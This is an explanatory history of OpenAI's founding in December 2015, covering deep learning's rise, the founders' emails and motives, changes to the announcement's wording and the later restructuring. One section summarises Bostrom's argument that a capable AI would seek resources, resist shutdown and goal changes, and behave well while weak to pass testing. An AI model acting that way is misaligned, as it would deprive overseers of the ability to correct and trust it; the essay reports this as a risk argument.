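# The Founding of OpenAI in 2015 and Its Promise of Open Research

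## AI research and the fear of AI in 2015

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory, which a group of investors and researchers announced on 11 December 2015 in a post called "Introducing OpenAI". The laboratory had $1 billion in promised funding and a policy of publishing its research, and it aimed to prevent a small group from controlling advanced AI. OpenAI has since become one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and two of its founders have fought in court over what they promised. People who think AI is dangerous still disagree about whether starting the laboratory increased or reduced the danger. Much of their disagreement depends on what AI could do in 2015 and who was building it.

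### What deep learning had done by 2015

Most of the excitement of the time came from one technique, deep learning. In *Deep Learning*, their 2015 review for Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe it as a way for programs with many layers of processing to learn their own representations of data. To get earlier programs to tell a cat from a dog, an expert had to decide which features of the picture mattered and write code to extract them, which LeCun and colleagues say took considerable skill in each new field. A deep network finds the features itself. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into a slightly more abstract description, roughly edges first, then shapes, then whole objects. In training, the network receives a labelled picture and produces a guess. Backpropagation then works out whether a small increase in each of the network's millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters)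 would make the error larger or smaller, and the training program shifts each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes over a million pictures, the layers pick out whatever features help with the task.

A 2012 result in an annual image-recognition contest won the field over to deep learning. The contest used more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories and kept the answers to the test pictures secret, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014). The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Before 2012 the best error was 25.8%. That year the only deep-learning entry, AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, reached 16.4%, about ten points ahead of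 the runner-up, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). By 2014 nearly every entrant used deep learning. The winning error fell to 6.7% that year and to 3.57% in 2015, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error at about 5%.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds. The human figure comes mostly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the pictures. He was then a Stanford student and later became one of OpenAI's first researchers. Much of the difficulty also came from tasks like telling dog breeds apart, which few people learn to do.

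DeepMind, a small London company, used the same kind of network to choose actions from pictures. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, described a program that learned 1980s video games from the pixels on the screen, without being told what a ball or a spaceship was. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. For a screen s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future score to expect after each joystick move a. Once the program has made the move, collected a reward r and reached the next screen s′, training pushes Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This is the reward just received plus γ times the best value available from the new screen, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less.

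By February 2015 DeepMind had extended the method to 49 games, and on more than half of them the program reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, calls learning to play from raw pixels a major achievement, though the program did poorly on a few games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points come only after a long run of correct moves.

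Researchers were impressed that the method needed so little change from one task to the next. LeCun and colleagues listed speech recognition, drug discovery and genomics among its uses, alongside vision. The improvement also seemed to come from things money could buy. In 2012 only four ImageNet entrants used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that make it practical to train large networks. Two years later 110 did, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A laboratory that could pay for chips, and for the few people who knew how to use them, had good reason to expect further improvement.

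### The laboratories, and Google's purchase of DeepMind

Leading deep-learning researchers were moving to companies. Google had two of the strongest groups in 2015: Google Brain, its own deep-learning team in California, and DeepMind. Facebook had hired Yann LeCun from New York University at the end of 2013 to run Facebook AI Research. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, their co-author on the Nature review, was the only one of the three who worked solely for a university, in Montreal. Companies also began to win the ImageNet competition. A Toronto team won in 2012, Google won in 2014, with an Oxford group close behind, and Microsoft won in 2015. Stanford and Berkeley also had strong groups. Researchers at the companies still published much of their work at academic conferences.

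Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company to build general-purpose learning programs, with money from investors including Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Google confirmed the purchase but refused to give the price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, cited a figure of $400 million from the news site Re/code, which had not disclosed its source. An AFP report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, and some later accounts go as high as $650 million. All of these figures come from press reports. Even the lowest was a remarkable sum for a firm with a one-page website. Within days, Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, described the purchase as part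 of a contest between technology companies.

### Artificial general intelligence and two reasons to fear it

None of these programs had anything like general intelligence. DeepMind had to train a new network for each game, and one that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work; OpenAI's founders used the term "human-level AI" in their announcement. In 2015 it was a distant goal, and nobody knew how long it would take to reach. Pressenza reported that most of the AI researchers at a conference that January guessed it would arrive before 2060, while some experts still thought it was centuries away. The conference was about the future of AI, so the 2060 figure reflects the views of researchers interested in that subject rather than the field as a whole.

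*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the fear its standard form. Its central argument, about control, begins with the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, including a foolish one that its makers specified badly. Bostrom adds that nearly every aim gives a system reasons to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and keep its goals from being changed. On this argument, a capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction. It might also behave well while it was weak, which would make testing a poor safeguard. Many researchers thought these worries premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared them in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

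A separate worry applies even if the control problem has a perfect solution. If an AGI does exactly what its owner wants, the outcome depends on who the owner is, and a company, a government or one person might gain an advantage that nobody else could undo, a risk Bostrom also discussed. Both fears grow with the speed of the change from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. In a "hard takeoff", where that change happens too fast for others to respond, nobody gets a second chance to fix a bad goal, and the first developer to get there has no rivals left. But a remedy for one danger can worsen the other, because giving powerful AI to many people breaks up a monopoly and also multiplies the number of people who might lose control of it.

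The conference where researchers gave those guesses made the fear of losing control of AI more respectable. The Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped to organise it, and the centre's co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, an account by the university's CRASSH. To encourage candour, the organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) explains. The main public record is therefore slides and a guest list. The people alarmed by AGI overlapped to a fair degree with the people trying to build it. Musk and all three founders of DeepMind attended, as a participant noted in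 *Slides online from The Future of AI*, and both Musk and Tallinn had been early investors in DeepMind.

An open letter followed, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. Later that month Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

### Four founders, an investor and a legal form

Musk had recommended Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers in August 2014, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had also quarrelled about the subject with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google.

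Sam Altman, who turned 30 in 2015, had founded the location-sharing startup Loopt and had been president of Y Combinator since 2014. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Greg Brockman left university to join the payments company Stripe as one of its first engineers and later became its chief technology officer. He left Stripe in 2015, looking for a way to work in AI.

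Ilya Sutskever, who created AlexNet with Krizhevsky and Hinton, had joined Google in 2013 when it bought the small company the three had formed. He was the only one of the four well known in AI research, and he left Google Brain to join OpenAI.

Y Combinator (YC) invests in very young companies. In 2015 it paid about $120,000 for 7% of each one and gave the founders three months of advice, which ended with a presentation to other investors. Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe all went through it, so its president, Sam Altman, knew many engineers and many rich people. In October 2015 Altman added a nonprofit arm, YC Research, for work too slow or open-ended for a startup.

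OpenAI took the form of a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from federal income tax. Founders of such a nonprofit create a corporation under state law by filing a certificate that states its purpose. The corporation then asks the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to recognise the exemption. A 501(c)(3) has no shareholders and must serve charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes. It may pay its staff well if the pay is reasonable for the work, but it may not pass its earnings to insiders. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public use. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. The charity files a yearly return that anyone can read, and state attorneys general can sue if someone misuses its assets. Under Treasury regulations, one way scientific research can qualify as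 work in the public interest is by making its results available to the public.

A charity may also own and control a profit-making business, and OpenAI later did so on a scale nobody had tried before.

### From 2015 to the present form

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 December 2015 | OpenAI, Inc. comes into existence as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware |
| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce the laboratory, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs |
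| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of the principles it means to follow |
| 2019 | The nonprofit sets up a for-profit subsidiary that caps the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment; Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman as chief executive and takes him back five days later |
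| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes to release the business from the nonprofit's control, a plan it drops in May 2025 |
| 28 October 2025 | The for-profit becomes a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation |
| May 2026 | Musk loses a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman; the jury finds that he sued too late |
| June 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it has filed to sell shares to the public, a sale that Altman later puts off until 2027 |

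A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' returns. When the 2025 deal closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Profits are no longer capped, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out, and everyone now holds ordinary shares.

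Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of stock would let the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Not For Private Gain, another group of critics, writes in its *November update* that the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. This is a great deal of control on paper, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so it would largely be up to the company's own directors to overrule the company. Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concludes that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission.

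Altman's public argument has changed less than OpenAI's structure. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that he published an essay alongside its June 2026 IPO filing, arguing that AI should be widely distributed and that no handful of companies or governments should control it.

*OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the nonprofit was still in control in December 2026. The New York Times had just obtained the Foundation's latest tax return. According to the Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, more than any other charity in the country. It gave away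 about $41 million that year.

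## What the announcement of 11 December 2015 said

Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and "the OpenAI team" signed the announcement, a blog post of about 600 words. Altman expected it to go out at 1:30 p.m. California time on a Friday, according to emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that many of the people the founders hoped to hire were in Montreal that week for the Neural Information Processing Systems meeting (NIPS), the biggest technical conference on AI. The post is still on OpenAI's website under its original date, slightly altered (OpenAI, 2015).

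### The goal and the reasons for it

The founders began by describing OpenAI as a non-profit research company. Its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. This goal commits the laboratory to advancing AI but leaves it free to decide which way of doing so is best for humanity. That could mean publishing everything, or publishing nothing if the founders came to think that secrecy served people better.

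OpenAI said it had chosen to be a nonprofit because a laboratory with no financial obligations can "better focus on a positive human impact". It added that it wanted to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. The post contains no promise to remain a nonprofit.

The founders also wanted AI to extend "individual human wills" and to reach people widely and evenly, an aim they linked to "the spirit of liberty". They did not explain the phrase about wills, but it most naturally means that each person's AI should serve that person's purposes, as a tool does, and that no single system or owner should decide things for everybody. This addresses the fear of concentrated power but does little about the fear of losing control, since a machine that resists correction is not an extension of anyone's will. The founders seem to have assumed that people would be able to steer the AIs they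 were given.

The announcement then gives a short history of the field, mostly to explain why the founders would not name a date for human-level AI. Researchers once expected that solving a task like chess would show them how to build human-level intelligence. But the programs that solved chess searched through a huge number of moves, a method much less general than people had hoped for. Deep learning later proved more general than expected, working on one kind of problem after another. The founders expected AI's limits to keep shrinking until, "in the extreme case", programs matched people at virtually every intellectual task, but they thought it hard to predict when.

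The founders wrote that human-level AI might do society enormous good, or enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both an AI that goes wrong by itself and one that works perfectly for the wrong person. The post has almost nothing else on the dangers. The founders thought that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest, and they hoped to grow OpenAI into one. They did not write that OpenAI meant to build human-level AI first, though Altman had privately told Musk in June that the mission "would be to create the first general AI".

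The announcement does not name Google, DeepMind or Facebook. It introduces Brockman as the former chief technology officer of Stripe, but describes Sutskever, who had just left Google, only as a world expert in machine learning. The only trace of Google is a hyperlink. The cached copy in Longterm Wiki's *Introducing OpenAI (Founding Announcement, December 2015)* shows that the word "dream", in a sentence about computers starting to create and to dream, links to a Guardian article on Google's image-recognition network. The omission of the rivals was probably deliberate. When Brockman sent Musk an early draft on 22 November, he wrote that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company.

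### The promise on publication

The word "open" appears in the post only in the laboratory's name, and the term "open source" does not appear. The founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code".

The announcement said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code." This did not require publication, so a researcher could decline to publish, and the laboratory could withhold a result, without breaking the promise. A paper without code would also satisfy it. The founders did not mention training data or trained models, though outsiders may need both to reproduce a result.

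The founders made a firmer commitment on patents, which "will be shared with the world", but they put "(if any)" after "patents" and did not define sharing. Sharing could mean a free licence for everybody or only a promise not to sue. The founders also expected to "work with companies to research and deploy new technologies", so commercial partners were part of the plan from the first day, on terms that the founders did not specify.

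Altman went much further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy published with the launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with people worried about AI, quotes the interview at length. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", and added that anything the group developed would be available to all.

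Press reports tended to state the promise more strongly than the announcement did. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported in Fortune on launch day that any advances would be made public. Future Timeline's *OpenAI* (2015) reported that the laboratory would collaborate by making its research open source. Andrej Karpathy, one of the first researchers, stayed closer to the announcement's wording when he told an interviewer a week or two after the launch that "we are not obligated to share everything". He said the name was in that sense a misnomer, although sharing was the default.

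So within weeks there were two public promises, Altman's, which covered everything, and the written one, which allowed some secrecy. The written one is better evidence of what the founders had agreed, since they had worked on it for weeks and two of them signed it, while Altman's better reflects what ordinary news readers would have believed.

### The people, the donors and the money

| Role in the announcement | Names |
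| --- | --- |
| Research director | Ilya Sutskever |
| Chief technology officer | Greg Brockman |
| Other founding members | Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata, Wojciech Zaremba |
| Advisers | Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay, Sergey Levine, Vishal Sikka |
| Co-chairs | Sam Altman, Elon Musk |
| Donors | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys, YC Research |

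There was no chief executive. Several of the people and organisations on the list had close ties to one another. Altman, Brockman and Musk were donors who would also help run the laboratory. Three of the nine donors, Altman, Livingston and YC Research, came from the investment firm Y Combinator, which Livingston had co-founded. Sikka, an adviser, was chief executive of Infosys, an Indian software company that was also a donor. Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn, and Thiel had co-founded PayPal.

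The founders wrote that the donors together "have committed $1 billion", a total that Musk had proposed less than three weeks earlier. They gave no payment dates or figures for individual donors, and did not explain whether Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, would give money or computing time. In the same sentence as the total, they said they expected to spend "only" a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Other accounts could obscure that qualification. Higginbotham wrote that the backers were banding together "to invest $1 billion", and Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, wrote of a billion dollars in initial funding, which suggests money already in the bank. A later copy of OpenAI's "About" page still lists the same six individuals as sponsors, with a separate heading for companies that had donated access to their products.

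The list of people explains why later writers disagree about how many co-founders OpenAI had. The post lists seven "other founding members" and does not use the word "co-founder". "Other" implies that Sutskever and Brockman were founding members too, which makes nine. Altman and Musk appear only as co-chairs and donors. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, includes them in his tally of the original team, which brings it to eleven. Fortune (2024) used that total when Schulman left, reporting that three of the 11 original founders remained. The three were Altman, Brockman and Zaremba, so only two would have remained by the count of nine, which excludes Altman.

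Other writers use "founder" only for the people who started the project. The Information, a technology news site, names only Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, while other accounts add Musk as a fourth. None of these counts is simply wrong, but a claim about what "the founders" intended may rest on the views of as few as three people or as many as eleven.

### How Musk and Altman drafted the opening

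On the morning of 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Altman replied about an hour later with a revision. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes both versions, so readers can compare the wording.

| Subject | Musk's draft | Altman's revision | Published text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | unchanged | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
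| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| Power | "not overly concentrated" | not "in the hands of the few" | no mention |
| Where AI should lead | "the future desired by the sum of humanity" | cut | cut |
| The drawback for recruits | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" | unchanged | "the work is difficult" |

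The announcement kept much of Musk's draft, including the goal of benefiting humanity as a whole, the phrases "individual human wills" and "spirit of liberty", and the closing appeal to "the best in the field". It is unclear how much of this came from Brockman's earlier draft, because the emails contain only a link to that document.

The most important change is to the line on spreading AI. In both drafts, OpenAI was to disseminate the technology. In the published text, the founders say they believe in wide distribution but no longer say who will bring it about. The phrase "evenly distributed" also replaced the explicit warning about concentrated power, so people who read only the post could miss what worried the founders most.

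Cutting the line about pay took away most of the point of the announcement's closing sentence. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low, defended the goal and the structure, and ended with "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field," which contrasted ideals with money. In the published version, the drawback is that the work is difficult, which would hardly put off a good researcher.

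Above his draft, Musk wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," and added that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that". This was rather unfair, because Brockman had written on 22 November that the most important thing was to appeal to the research community, or at least to the part of it he wanted to hire. Musk himself had then asked for a post aimed more at the general public, with a longer version for recruits linked at the end.

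The emails give only limited support for a cynical reading of Musk's remark, in which the ideals were merely a recruiting tool. Altman was already writing to Musk about using AI for "individual empowerment" in June, months before the announcement, although he was trying to recruit Musk at the time. The remark explains why the post contains so little detail about how the plan would work. The post was written to persuade researchers with better-paid offers to join.

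### The missing word "safely"

The published post said that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The founders had added the word "safely", which is in neither draft of 8 December. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, and Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI* on a personal blog, both reproduced the full post with this wording on the day it was published. The same phrase appears in Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, published moments after the post; in *OpenAI and other news* (2015) from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the control of AI; and in AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), published the next day.

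The text now on OpenAI's website ends the sentence with "as possible" and omits the original's "safely". In the original, safety limited how far AI should spread, and OpenAI could have cited that limit when it withheld something dangerous. The only limit in the current text is what is possible. "Safely" was also the only form of the word "safe" in the original post, so the current version contains none.

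OpenAI probably made the change over the first weekend. Bit-tech's *Tech giants form non-profit OpenAI group* (2015) quoted the new wording at 11:56 on Monday 14 December. The change may have come earlier, since the Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, also has the new wording, but its editors could have updated the article afterwards. Future Timeline still printed "safely" on 16 December, but this is weak evidence of a later change because writers often copy quotations from earlier reports.

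The page has no note acknowledging or explaining the change. Someone has also replaced the Twitter handle and removed the email address at the bottom, so the online post is not an exact record of what the founders published.

When Slate Star Codex attacked the plan as reckless on 17 December, it quoted the announcement's opening without the word "safely". Its argument relies more on Altman's interview than on the announcement, but readers who first learned of OpenAI from that essay did not see that the founders had put a limit on distribution.

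Safety returned to the mission about six months later, in June 2016, when *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016) described it as building "safe AI" and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The wording was similar to that of December 2015, but OpenAI now wanted to distribute the benefits of AI rather than AI itself. A laboratory can share those benefits while keeping the system that produces them to itself.

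## The case against leaving AI to Google and DeepMind

The founders did not mention Google in their announcement, but they wrote about it constantly in private emails. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, so lawyers on both sides had a large influence on which ones anyone can read. Even so, the emails are a better source than anything the founders published on why they wanted a new laboratory.

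### Altman's email of 25 May 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. The message, which Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court file, is only a few lines long. Its argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. Someone will therefore build it.
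3. It would be better for someone other than Google to build it first.
4. The technology should belong to the world, through some kind of nonprofit.

Altman therefore asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thought it could attract many of the 50 or so best people in the field. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

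Altman had been developing the first premise on his blog. In *Technology predictions*, a post from early 2015, he listed experts who had wrongly ruled out space travel and nuclear energy, and ended with the "many otherwise smart people" who found superhuman machine intelligence ridiculous. Those mistakes are a reason to think AI possible, but not unstoppable. He made the stronger case in another post, *The Software Revolution*. He wrote that few countries could build an atomic bomb, mainly because enriching uranium took the resources of a nation, and much less because the knowledge was kept secret. He expected AI to be different because a few hundred people in an office building, with only laptops, might be able to develop an AI that could end human life, and no government can monitor every office.

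But in a post about regulation, Altman thought it more likely that superhuman AI would come from very smart people "with a lot of resources", probably with US companies involved. He expected most such companies to obey the law, and he wanted governments to inspect their progress and impose safeguards, such as keeping advanced systems on computers with no network connection. This fits poorly with his point about laptops, and so does what happened later. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that by July 2017 Sutskever was asking Musk for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, and that he guessed the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion. A project that needs so much hardware is a good deal closer to enriching uranium than to working on a laptop. AI may still be impossible to stop, because of the profits or the rivalry between countries, but the reason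 Altman gave now looks weak.

The second premise follows from the first, but it leaves the timing open. Altman thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. Even if nobody could prevent it forever, it might have been possible to delay it by ten years, which would have left more time for the safety research he was calling for. He still wanted regulation and told Musk that the project would "aggressively support" it, but in June he proposed holding back a public letter on the subject until the laboratory was under way.

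The conclusion depends on the third premise, because someone who accepted only the first two could just as well join Google and work on safety there, or spend the money on lobbying. Altman's email gave no argument for this premise, which requires several further claims to be true. First, it matters who finishes first only if the first developer gains a lasting advantage. Altman did believe something like this, since he had written on his blog that what happened with the first superhuman AI seemed very important. Google must also be a worse owner than the newcomer, and he did not explain why it would be. Finally, the newcomer must have a real chance of winning, for which Altman offered only his sense that good researchers would come, and it must not make matters worse by causing Google to hurry.

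The fourth premise specifies who "someone other than Google" should be, since Facebook or Baidu would also have fit that description. A November draft of the launch post, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, compared AGI to the International Space Station, as something humankind should achieve together and the world should own. Under Altman's plan of 24 June, however, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

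### Many AIs as a check on any one

The founders also argued that wide access to advanced AI would protect against its misuse, an argument that does not depend on disliking Google. In March 2016 a Wired fact-checker asked Brockman whether OpenAI thought that putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was the best protection against a dangerous one in private hands. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. Altman and Musk had made much the same case to Steven Levy at the launch. Altman was confident because he thought that most people are good and can together contain the few who are not.

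Banks would be helpless against a criminal with a very capable AI if nobody else had anything like it. But if the banks, the police and the software companies all had systems about as good, they could look for the same weaknesses, fix them and trace the attack. Altman had outlined this argument on his blog in February, writing that people who can synthesise new diseases may also be able to synthesise vaccines, and that a good AI might stop a bad one. The November draft went further by describing "distributed AGI", with many independent agents working for many different people and cooperating "rather than try to control each other". The founders cut that passage before publication and replaced it with the line about individual human wills, which first appears in Musk's version of 8 December.

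The argument works only under fairly strict conditions. The agents must be about equally capable, so it fails in a hard takeoff. Sharing the software would not be enough to make them equal, since someone with a thousand times as many chips could run far more of it. Defence must also keep pace with attack, and Altman's own example suggests it may not, because a new virus can spread around the world while the vaccine is still in trials. Finally, the agents must do what their users want, which assumes that somebody has solved the control problem. Brockman told Wired's fact-checker that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

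It is also odd that Altman made this argument, because "The Software Revolution", which he wrote ten months before proposing to give AI to everybody, had listed among the biggest risks of the age that AI might put enormous destructive power in the hands of small groups or even individuals. The two positions are consistent if small groups will get the technology no matter what anyone does, because defenders would then need it too. But that reasoning relies on the first premise of the May email, so the earlier point about laptops applies here as well.

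The two arguments are also in tension. The May email calls for a laboratory that builds general AI before Google does, while the argument from many agents requires that nobody be far ahead. Altman combined them in June, when he told Musk that the project should build general AI before anyone else and then use it to give individuals more power. Under that plan, OpenAI alone would hold the technology until it distributed it, and the outcome would depend on who controlled OpenAI during that period.

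### Musk, Page and DeepMind

Musk's reasons were more personal. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page at Musk's 44th birthday party, in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

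This does not rest on Musk's word alone, since the reporters interviewed two guests at the party. The physicist Max Tegmark also describes Page's general outlook in his book *Life 3.0*, where Page argues passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The dates make this hard to accept. Altman proposed the project in May 2015 and Musk agreed to its outline on 24 June, so a quarrel in July came too late to start it. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023), and an earlier quarrel could have shaped Musk's answer to Altman. But Musk himself testified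 to a meeting in 2015. Perhaps the two men argued more than once. The surviving emails begin with Altman's proposal, and the quarrel can at most explain why Musk was so willing to back it.

Other parts of the story seem to come only from Musk. He testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as the AI survived, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. That is much harsher than the view Tegmark reported. Musk also said that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever, who committed to OpenAI in December. But Metz and colleagues report that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the summer party.

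Musk's interest in DeepMind was older. He met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis told him that AI belonged on his list of threats to civilisation, along with world war and asteroids. *The control key* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography, reports that Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. When Google moved to buy the company, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell and, according to Isaacson, said that Page should not control the future of AI. Isaacson quotes both Hassabis and Musk in the book, so this account is somewhat better supported than the courtroom story, but the released emails cannot confirm it because they begin in May 2015. Musk made money on the sale but lost whatever influence he had over DeepMind.

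Musk and Reid Hoffman, who became one of OpenAI's donors, attended the first meeting of DeepMind's new ethics board on 14 August 2015, held at SpaceX beside Musk's office. By then Musk had known about Altman's plan for nearly three months and had agreed to its outline. Hassabis was furious when OpenAI appeared. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby's account, in which Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis.

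Two months after the launch, Brockman asked Musk how much OpenAI should pay to win recruits from its rivals. Musk told him to offer more. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk's phrase is probably a hostile description of something Hassabis did believe. According to *Book review*, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by getting the best developers onto a single team. People sometimes likened this idea to a Manhattan Project, and Altman had used the same comparison.

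There is a serious case for Hassabis's plan, because a team with no rivals has no reason to hurry and can stop to test a system that worries it without losing the lead to somebody more reckless. OpenAI's founders objected that whoever ran the team, or owned the company it belonged to, would end up with all the power. Which side is right depends a good deal on whether careless competitors or an unaccountable winner would do more harm. The plan also required everyone to join a single team, which was unlikely even before OpenAI existed because Facebook and Baidu were already building their own laboratories.

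The trial added less evidence than its publicity suggested. Musk testified that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and had settled on an open-source nonprofit. His lawsuit depended on the founders having promised something of that sort, so he had every reason to remember it that way. An email from April 2016 is better evidence of his motive. When a New York Times columnist wanted his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical", Musk wrote to an aide. Without mentioning Page, he said the reason for creating OpenAI was that many people should share the power of AI, with no single company or person in charge of it.

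### Was Google as dominant as the founders feared?

Google was an odd target for this criticism in some respects. Its researchers and DeepMind's published a great deal, including the Atari work that had made DeepMind famous. In November 2015, a month before OpenAI's launch, Google released TensorFlow, its main software for building neural networks, as free, open-source software. DeepMind's founders had also thought about who should control AGI before Musk and Altman acted. When they sold the company, they required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did but refused these conditions, as Metz and colleagues report, and DeepMind sold to Google.

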